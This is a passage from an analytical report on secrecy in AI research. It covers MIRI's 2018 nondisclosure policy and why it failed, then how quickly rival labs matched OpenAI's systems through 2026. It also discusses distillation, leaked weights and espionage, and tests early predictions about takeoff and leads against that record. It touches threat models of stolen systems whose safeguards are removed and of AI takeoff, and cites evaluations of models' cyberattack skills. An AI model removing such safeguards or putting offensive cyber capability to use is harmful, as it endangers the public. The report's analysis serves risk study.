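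Yudkowsky expected such a project to spend at least a year with a system it could not yet use safely. During that time, he thought, anyone who stole the system could make it dangerous by removing its safeguards. If the code leaked to the whole world, he thought catastrophe would follow automatically. He considered catastrophe extremely likely even if only several governments or commercial spies obtained the code, because each would fear the others and at least one would get the safety question wrong. He judged operational security by whether rivals could get the code, or enough information to recreate it within about a year. A rival that could recreate it sooner could finish while the careful project was still making its own system safe.

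He thought leaked ideas were dangerous too. If the main ideas and lessons leaked from a project that would have succeeded, he expected that a rival could build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour and in less time. A project that had taken 500 person-years would then take the rival 50. This estimate is a guess and assumes that the rival has the computers it needs, but it explains why he was as strict about closure as about stolen code.

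Yudkowsky also considered the danger from a project's own leaders. In a project with adequate opsec, the technical staff could erase the disks if the board suddenly decided to release the AI to everyone, and the board would not object. He was thinking of Elon Musk, who he believed had wanted to open-source AI with superhuman abilities in 2015. He doubted that anyone should try for excellent opsec, since the governments able to provide it were unlikely to be trustworthy owners of the AI.

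A reader of the 2022 version pointed out that the scheme did not cover researchers who quit a secure project and use what they learned at a competitor or their own company. Dividing up information limits how much each of them takes. But the project cannot work without people who understand the whole design, and they are the ones a competitor would most like to hire.

### How others received the policy

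Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* that MIRI was the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings, and called the decision the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about dangerous research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step would be useful if only because it would produce evidence about its consequences.

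Readers on the forum LessWrong were mostly sympathetic, though several pointed out drawbacks. Commenting on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which linked to the announcement, Ben Pace agreed that isolation helps people think, citing the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who valued his years of working alone. But he called the policy very bad for outreach and for building the field, and accepted it only because MIRI had decided to concentrate on research. The problem of inner walls was familiar to David Manheim from biosecurity, where experts avoid discussing threats in public in case they give someone ideas.

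Donald Hobson worried about people who might join MIRI in five years, since they prepare by reading its work. He suggested posting rough notes once these were clearly safe. A doctoral student writing as TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on related problems and expected to be frustrated if he ended up repeating what MIRI had already found.

John Maxwell, an outside critic, objected that MIRI used the word "optimization" both for finding the best value of a mathematical function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences, which he thought were very different activities. The objection might have mattered a good deal to a programme seeking new foundations for optimisation, but it is hard to judge whether he was right, because he had only Soares's general description to go on. He also argued for several independent safety teams, since if one team misses a fatal flaw, another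 may still catch it. Such teams need not publish while they work, but someone eventually has to compare their results.

### What became of the research

In May 2019 MIRI reported that progress on the new programme in 2018 had been steady and significant but much slower than it wanted, partly because of ordinary software difficulties. It also compared its published Agent Foundations work with predictions that Scott Garrabrant, who led that research, had made a year earlier. Progress fell short in three of five categories and matched the prediction in two. These scores covered only the public research, and more had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected. MIRI then stopped making such predictions because it could not tell what it would disclose, so outsiders lost one of their few ways of checking its progress.

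Even a result that MIRI meant to publish could take a long time to appear. In the 2018 announcement, Soares said that he had solved the original version of a problem about how an agent can trust its successors, and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". The paper was still forthcoming six months later.

MIRI did not run short of money after the decision. Its spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to about $3.75 million in 2018 and over $7.4 million in 2020, though some of the 2020 spending went on moving staff during the pandemic. The number of new donors fell by 27 per cent in 2018, but the policy became public only in late November, and donations in 2017 had been unusually high because of a cryptocurrency boom. By 2020 roughly two-thirds of MIRI's support came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. Secrecy may have made MIRI more dependent on a few funders, because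 a large foundation, unlike an ordinary donor, can ask for a private briefing.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work poorly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. The work had also moved too slowly given how soon he thought general AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others turned to new experiments. MIRI still published other research that year, including Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings.

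After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI turned in 2023 to policy and public communication. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI now hoped mainly for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI's strategic writing had already become more open. Rob Bensinger, who posted the "Six Dimensions" document in 2022, said that MIRI was less sure which research would help and saw more value than before in frank public discussion. MIRI later formed a team to work on technical questions of governance, and Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

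MIRI announced in *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations researchers, including Abram Demski. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that highly secret work had left him somewhat burned out because it was hard to see how it could do any good. MIRI had always assumed that something would happen if it found a good enough idea, but it was unclear to him what. He also thought that secret research went significantly slower because it lacked the feedback of public research, the opposite of what Soares had predicted in 2018. Both relied on personal impressions, but Demski had tried secret research by the time he wrote. He still believed that people should keep some research secret, particularly work on dangerous capabilities.

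MIRI's programme did not produce the insights that secrecy was meant to protect, so nobody can say whether rivals would have found them or whether the staff could have kept them secret. Even if nothing leaked, that would prove little, because few people would go to much trouble to steal an approach that did not work. The outcome also did not test MIRI's defences against a capable intelligence service, which would have had more interesting targets.

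Secrecy was probably not the main cause of the failure, though it may have made a hard problem harder. MIRI's leaders also lost hope in their more public research, for much the same reason. Bensinger wrote in 2022 that they thought general AI would arrive too soon for any of MIRI's projects to finish at the rate they were going. Still, two of Soares's three possible explanations were poor execution and a flaw in the theory, and outside critics might have noticed either.

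In late 2025, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, defended the organisation's record in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. A reader had complained that MIRI withheld most of its work, and asked what the secret projects had cost and whether they had led to anything. Sabien replied that people overestimated how much of MIRI's silence came from the fear of speeding up AI. He counted Agent Foundations as a clear success because many of its ideas had become basic to wider discussions of agency. He said that an ambitious research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021 and which was probably the programme Soares had given up on, had been the right bet but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". Sabien was speaking for himself, as a loyal employee. Unlike the later push, much of the Agent Foundations work was available for other researchers to read and build on, whatever MIRI did next.

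Outside researchers could do much less with MIRI's secret programme. The 2020 and 2024 updates described its failure only in general terms, without explaining the technical ideas or where they broke down. Publishing the ideas might still be risky if someone could repair them, as some MIRI staff hoped to do in 2020. But TurnTrout's worry about repeating MIRI's work also applies to its failed approaches, since a researcher who tries the same approach cannot find out from the updates where MIRI got stuck.

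## How quickly rivals have caught up since 2020

MIRI's secret programme produced little that anyone else wanted, so it could not show how long a group keeps a valuable idea to itself. The large laboratories offer a better test, because OpenAI in particular has several times built a system that its rivals lacked, and the dates when they matched it are mostly public.

Some developers release their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them, and nobody can take the files back afterwards. Others keep their models closed, and customers can use them only through the developer's own service. When an open-weight model catches up with the leader's, everyone with suitable computers becomes a potential competitor, whereas a closed model adds only its developer.

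### GPT-2 and the students at Brown

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs of text, but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) attributed the decision to fears of misuse, such as fake news. OpenAI was relying on others being unable to rebuild what it had described in public, although it was not trying to protect a lead.

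OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a 124-million-parameter version and reaching 774 million in August. It planned to release the full model a few months later, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version changed its mind. That same August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University built their own model of the full size and put its weights online. In *OpenGPT-2*, they pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate.

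OpenAI released the original on 5 November. It acknowledged that others had already published larger language models, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Withholding the weights had kept a model of that size out of public hands for about six months, until a university group with a small fraction of OpenAI's resources released one.

### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

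The table gives the intervals for OpenAI's next three important advances, measured from publication or release. The choice of comparable rival is partly a matter of judgement, particularly for GPT-4.

| OpenAI's system | First comparable rival | First comparable open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher (DeepMind), December 2020: 7 months | OPT-175B (Meta), May 2022: 23 months |
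| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), March 2024: 12 months | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), July 2024: 16 months |
| o1, September 2024 | R1 (DeepSeek), January 2025: 4 months | The same model |

The GPT-3 row comes from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities of how nine similar models came about. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months, but did not publish a paper about it until December 2021. For a year, anyone who judged by public releases would have overestimated OpenAI's lead. Cottier thought DeepMind could have published nine months sooner and OpenAI four months sooner, and that both had waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

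Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3. It was about 2 per cent less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, and researchers had to apply for the weights. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, had tried to replicate GPT-3 but hadn't succeeded.

GPT-4 kept its lead longer. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Well over a year after training ended, a speaker on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, said that open-weight models still did not come close to it and that the gap was widening. Google claimed in December 2023 that its Gemini Ultra was as good, but most people consider Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released three months later, the first real rival. That was about nineteen months after GPT-4's training ended.

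Secrecy may not explain why OpenAI's lead grew from seven months with GPT-3 to twelve with GPT-4. OpenAI had published GPT-3's design and training settings but disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. However, GPT-4 also took far more computing power, which would have delayed rivals even if they had known everything. OpenAI was also about as secretive about o1, which had a rival in four months.

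o1 was the first reasoning model, one that works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed with R1 and released the weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that measures AI progress, estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's computing power, though the o1 figure is a guess. Its author had also heard that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement. This is hearsay, and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before it told anyone, so the true lead was longer than the public one.

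A model can also match another on tests without being as useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, thought that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. They considered GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models from 2026, more useful, since these could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Judged by usefulness, rivals took much longer than four months to catch up with the first reasoning models.

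### How far behind the followers are now

The gap between the leading project and its nearest follower has lately been short. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. Most other estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, or American models with Chinese ones. These estimates measure how long a capability takes to reach a wider group, and the gaps they find are longer.

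| Who measured | What they compared | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, many tests | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | The same | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models, cyberattack skills | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
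| AISI | The same | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, cyberattack skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score and uses it to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on raw scores Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the scores are uncertain, so Epoch counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the data. Under this rule the average lag is four months. If the open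 model's score has to be higher outright, the average is six.

The same gap looks larger when measured in capability. It averages 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to achieve. Epoch warned that its figure probably understates the gap, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers tune them more aggressively for the public ones.

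By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran nine tests, two of them on tasks that were not public, and estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind, level with GPT-5. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on a public mathematics competition, compared with 92 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent.

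On CAISI's overall scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, objected that CAISI's choice of tests can exaggerate the gap, and said the gap on Epoch's index has been three to seven months since R1. It also noted that both organizations test models in a simple standard set-up with a fixed limit on text, rather than with the programming tools that developers train their models to use.

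*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked only at skills for attacking computer systems. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of that February. The model did worse on longer exercises. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which might take a human expert 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model of the previous November. AISI treated the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

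These lags measure past progress and may not hold for newer models. GLM-5.2 matched models that were four to seven months old, but in April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI did not claim that open-weight models would match those jumps as quickly. The Decoder reported that in a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at writing working attacks on a web browser. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists AISI's results, put the cyber gap at six to seven months in October, so it is unclear whether the narrowing AISI found has lasted.

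Release dates alone can mislead about how far behind a rival is. In February 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Some people on social media called it a cheap alternative, according to Fast Company Middle East, which stressed that nobody had suggested Z.ai copied anything. Training a large model takes months, so GLM-5 must have been under way long before Opus 4.6 came out. On Epoch's index GLM-5 scored 146.6 to Opus's 155.3, and OpenAI's o3 had scored slightly higher than GLM-5 ten months earlier.

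### Waiting for the price to fall

A follower can partly catch up just by waiting, because the computing power needed to reach a given level keeps falling. Earlier research covering 2012 to 2023 found that it fell about threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's governance team, found a yearly fall of between sixteenfold and sixtyfold for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the data were averaged. Its forecast for the coming year was about twentyfold, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

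If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and the computing power needed to build a given system falls by a factor *f* each year, the follower can build the leader's system after log 10 / log *f* years. The results below were calculated for this report.

| Fall in required computing power per year | Time for a follower with a tenth as much |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
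| 20 times | 9 months |
| 60 times | Just under 7 months |

A tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. The lower rows come close to the eight months that CAISI measured, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because MIRI's rate comes partly from the same followers' models and includes whatever those followers gained by copying. The rows still show how a rival can be badly short of chips and only months behind.

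### Publication and example

Followers needed different things from the leader depending on how close they already were. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google had the engineers, data and computers to build something like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but did not know it would be worth the trouble. They built their own once OpenAI's paper showed how useful such a model was and how predictably larger ones improved, and they needed nothing else that OpenAI published.

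Rivals could learn how far OpenAI had got from its published papers, without spying. Cottier estimated that without those papers, it would have taken six months, with a range of one to eighteen, for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws it relied on. Publication therefore probably gave away about half a year of OpenAI's lead.

Projects further behind made more use of published details. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's published settings instead of testing its own, which Cottier thought saved it a month. He estimated that knowing all the settings would save about 8 per cent of the computing power needed to replicate such a model. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks, presumably because Meta had more people who could write it.

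These savings are small compared with the cost of computing. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that OPT-175B's, two years later, cost $1.7 million, about a seventh as much. Meta used newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient. If they were six times as efficient, everything else, including what Meta had learned from OpenAI's publications, cut the remaining cost by less than a fifth.

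Epoch AI's essay gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. When DeepMind announced the system, it disclosed only an outline of the design. Knowing only that the method worked and roughly what it was, a small but capable academic team built a similar system within seven months, using perhaps half the computing power. The team's system scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2.

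### Staff who move

There is no good measure of how much rivals gain by hiring, but Cottier's estimates suggest that they need few people. He estimates that a project with $10 million to spend on computing in 2022 could have replicated GPT-3 with about four people who had a combined two years' experience of training large models. With $2 million, it would have needed the kind of talent and hardware that only three to seven laboratories in the world had. In the cases he studied, finding staff with the right experience was the second-largest obstacle, after computing power.

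However, people move in both directions, and the Epoch AI writer thought the richest laboratories probably gained on balance because they can pay the most. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earned around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. He also cited research on firms in general, which found that a firm's market value rises by 2 or 3 per cent when others in its field increase their research spending by 10 per cent. He didn't think an effect of this size could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

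A rival that hired the right person on the day of a release would still have to train a model. He allowed three months for that, during which the leader would keep advancing.

### Distillation, and who has admitted to it

Epoch AI's author thought distillation, or training on answers from the leader's model, was the most convincing of the routes that might help a poor rival more than a rich one. He guessed that it cuts the computing power needed several-fold if the rival wants broad abilities, and by much more if it wants to do well in only one area, such as mathematics. He doubted that it could close a tenfold gap.

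Training a smaller model on a stronger model's output takes surprisingly little data. DeepSeek trained smaller "student" models on about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of R1's output, and the larger students did better. On one set of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97.3 per cent, a student of almost the same size scored 94.3, and one about twenty-five times smaller scored 83.9. On a harder set, the smallest student scored only 28.9 per cent, against R1's 79.8.

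Developers dispute who has distilled whose models, that is, trained on their outputs. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs. DeepSeek's researchers later told reviewers of their R1 paper that the model had not been trained on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's systems, but acknowledged that its underlying model had been trained on web data that already contained a lot of AI-written text. Google has also complained about distillation. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It alleged that MiniMax had held at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which could have yielded around 100 billion tokens, twenty-five times as many as DeepSeek used to train its own student models.

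Anthropic can see its own customers' accounts, so it can know that somebody asked the questions, but it can't see what a competitor did with the answers. It also has a commercial interest in the matter. Outsiders have looked at the models' style for signs that one had learned from another. One comparison of the words each model uses unusually often suggested that DeepSeek had switched from learning from OpenAI's models to learning from Google's. Other comparisons have suggested that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's, so this evidence is weak too.

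If the accusations are true, customers broke the terms of a service, perhaps through disguised accounts, which is much less serious than breaking into a laboratory. A leader can limit distillation by hiding its model's reasoning, blocking suspicious customers or keeping its best model off the market. Each of these reduces what the leader can sell, since people buy the model for its answers.

### Leaked weights and stolen files

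In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights on an internet forum, and anyone could download them. According to Meta, a version with only 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests. The leak gave hobbyists a model of roughly GPT-3's quality nearly three years after GPT-3 came out.

The leak did not affect the lead at the front, because Meta was not the leader and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks later. But it showed how completely a secret of this kind can escape. Running a model is far cheaper than making one. Cottier estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $49 million in computing, including failed attempts, and that somebody with the weights of a similar model could run it for a day for $240 and produce 150 million words. A person who obtains the weights of a leading system avoids nearly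 all the computing cost of making it.

The clearest case of theft is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. American prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with copying confidential files while secretly working for companies in China, and a federal jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The files described the chips in Google's AI data centres and the software that makes them work together, but did not include model weights.

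Such files might be more useful than a recipe for a model to a rival short of computing power. But a rival that learned how Google connects its chips would still have to get the chips. Ding's conviction did not require proof that anyone had built anything with what he took, and nobody has shown that the theft helped a rival catch up sooner.

Cottier left leaks and espionage out of his study because they did not seem to have mattered up to 2022, and he listed them as a subject for further research. It is still hard to say much more. The security experts Kokotajlo quoted thought Chinese intelligence was probably inside the major laboratories, but there is no publicly known case of a state running a stolen copy of a leading closed model. Because successful theft would mostly stay hidden, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that it has not happened. It is somewhat stronger evidence that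 the lags in the table could have arisen without theft. Falling costs, published work and distillation are together roughly enough to explain them.

### The early claims against this record

Bostrom expected gaps of a few months to a few years between strategically important projects. The first rivals to GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 took between four and twelve months, which fits. But since early 2024 the median time at the top has been only about seven weeks, shorter than he expected. His comparison with cyclists, who have an easier ride just behind the leader, fits the evidence better. DeepMind was close behind OpenAI, needed only to see that the method worked, and caught up in seven months. Those further back needed chips and experienced staff, and took 23 months.

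By the rule from his one-year example, the leader needs a lead longer than a quarter of the takeoff. A seven-week lead would be enough only for a takeoff shorter than about six and a half months, while an eight-month lead, like that of American companies over DeepSeek on CAISI's tests, would be enough for one of up to 32 months. If recent gaps held, a takeoff of about a year would leave the leading American companies overlapping with one another but well ahead of the Chinese and open-weight developers.

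Several of these writers hoped a careful project would have more time than recent leaders have had. Bostrom's example allowed six months for control work, and Yudkowsky wanted a year or more. The lead has been changing hands every seven weeks, so no recent leader could have stopped for six months without losing it, however well it guarded its files.

Kokotajlo predicted in 2019 that leading companies would share less of their research, and they have. In 2022 Cottier estimated a 70 per cent chance that the three leading developers would publish less, and a few months later OpenAI disclosed little about how it had built GPT-4. So far the leader has not drawn further ahead, although secrecy was expected to have that effect. Since 2024 the top position has changed hands often among companies that keep most of their methods private. They may be finding the same ideas independently, hearing of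 them from new staff, or guessing them from each other's products. Any of these would weaken Kokotajlo's model, in which a secret idea speeds up only its owner.

The record gives less evidence of how much secrecy alone is worth, because the companies with the best-kept secrets also have the most chips. Epoch AI's author thought computing power mattered most in determining who can compete. He expected the gap between American and Chinese companies to stay about the same or widen over the next two or three years, because of American export limits and the difficulty of making chips in China. If he is right, DeepSeek's eight-month lag may have little to do with its rivals' secrets.

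Public tests also compare only what companies release. DeepMind kept Gopher internal for a year, and in 2026 the leading laboratories do not always release their strongest systems. A company may be further ahead than its products suggest, or a rival may also be holding back a stronger model. The seven-week figure is based on public releases, and the order inside the laboratories could be different.

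No project has yet gone through a takeoff of the kind Bostrom described. Every interval since GPT-2 comes from a period in which people did most of the research, so Kokotajlo's point that a lead of the same few months would be worth far more if progress were ten or a hundred times faster has not been tested. Epoch AI's author thought in April 2026 that companies with the best models were getting a noticeable but not decisive speed-up from them in their own research, and that this would probably change within a few years. If it does, a rival that needs three months to train a model from a leaked idea may find the idea out of date by the time it finishes, while one that steals the weights can start using them the same day.
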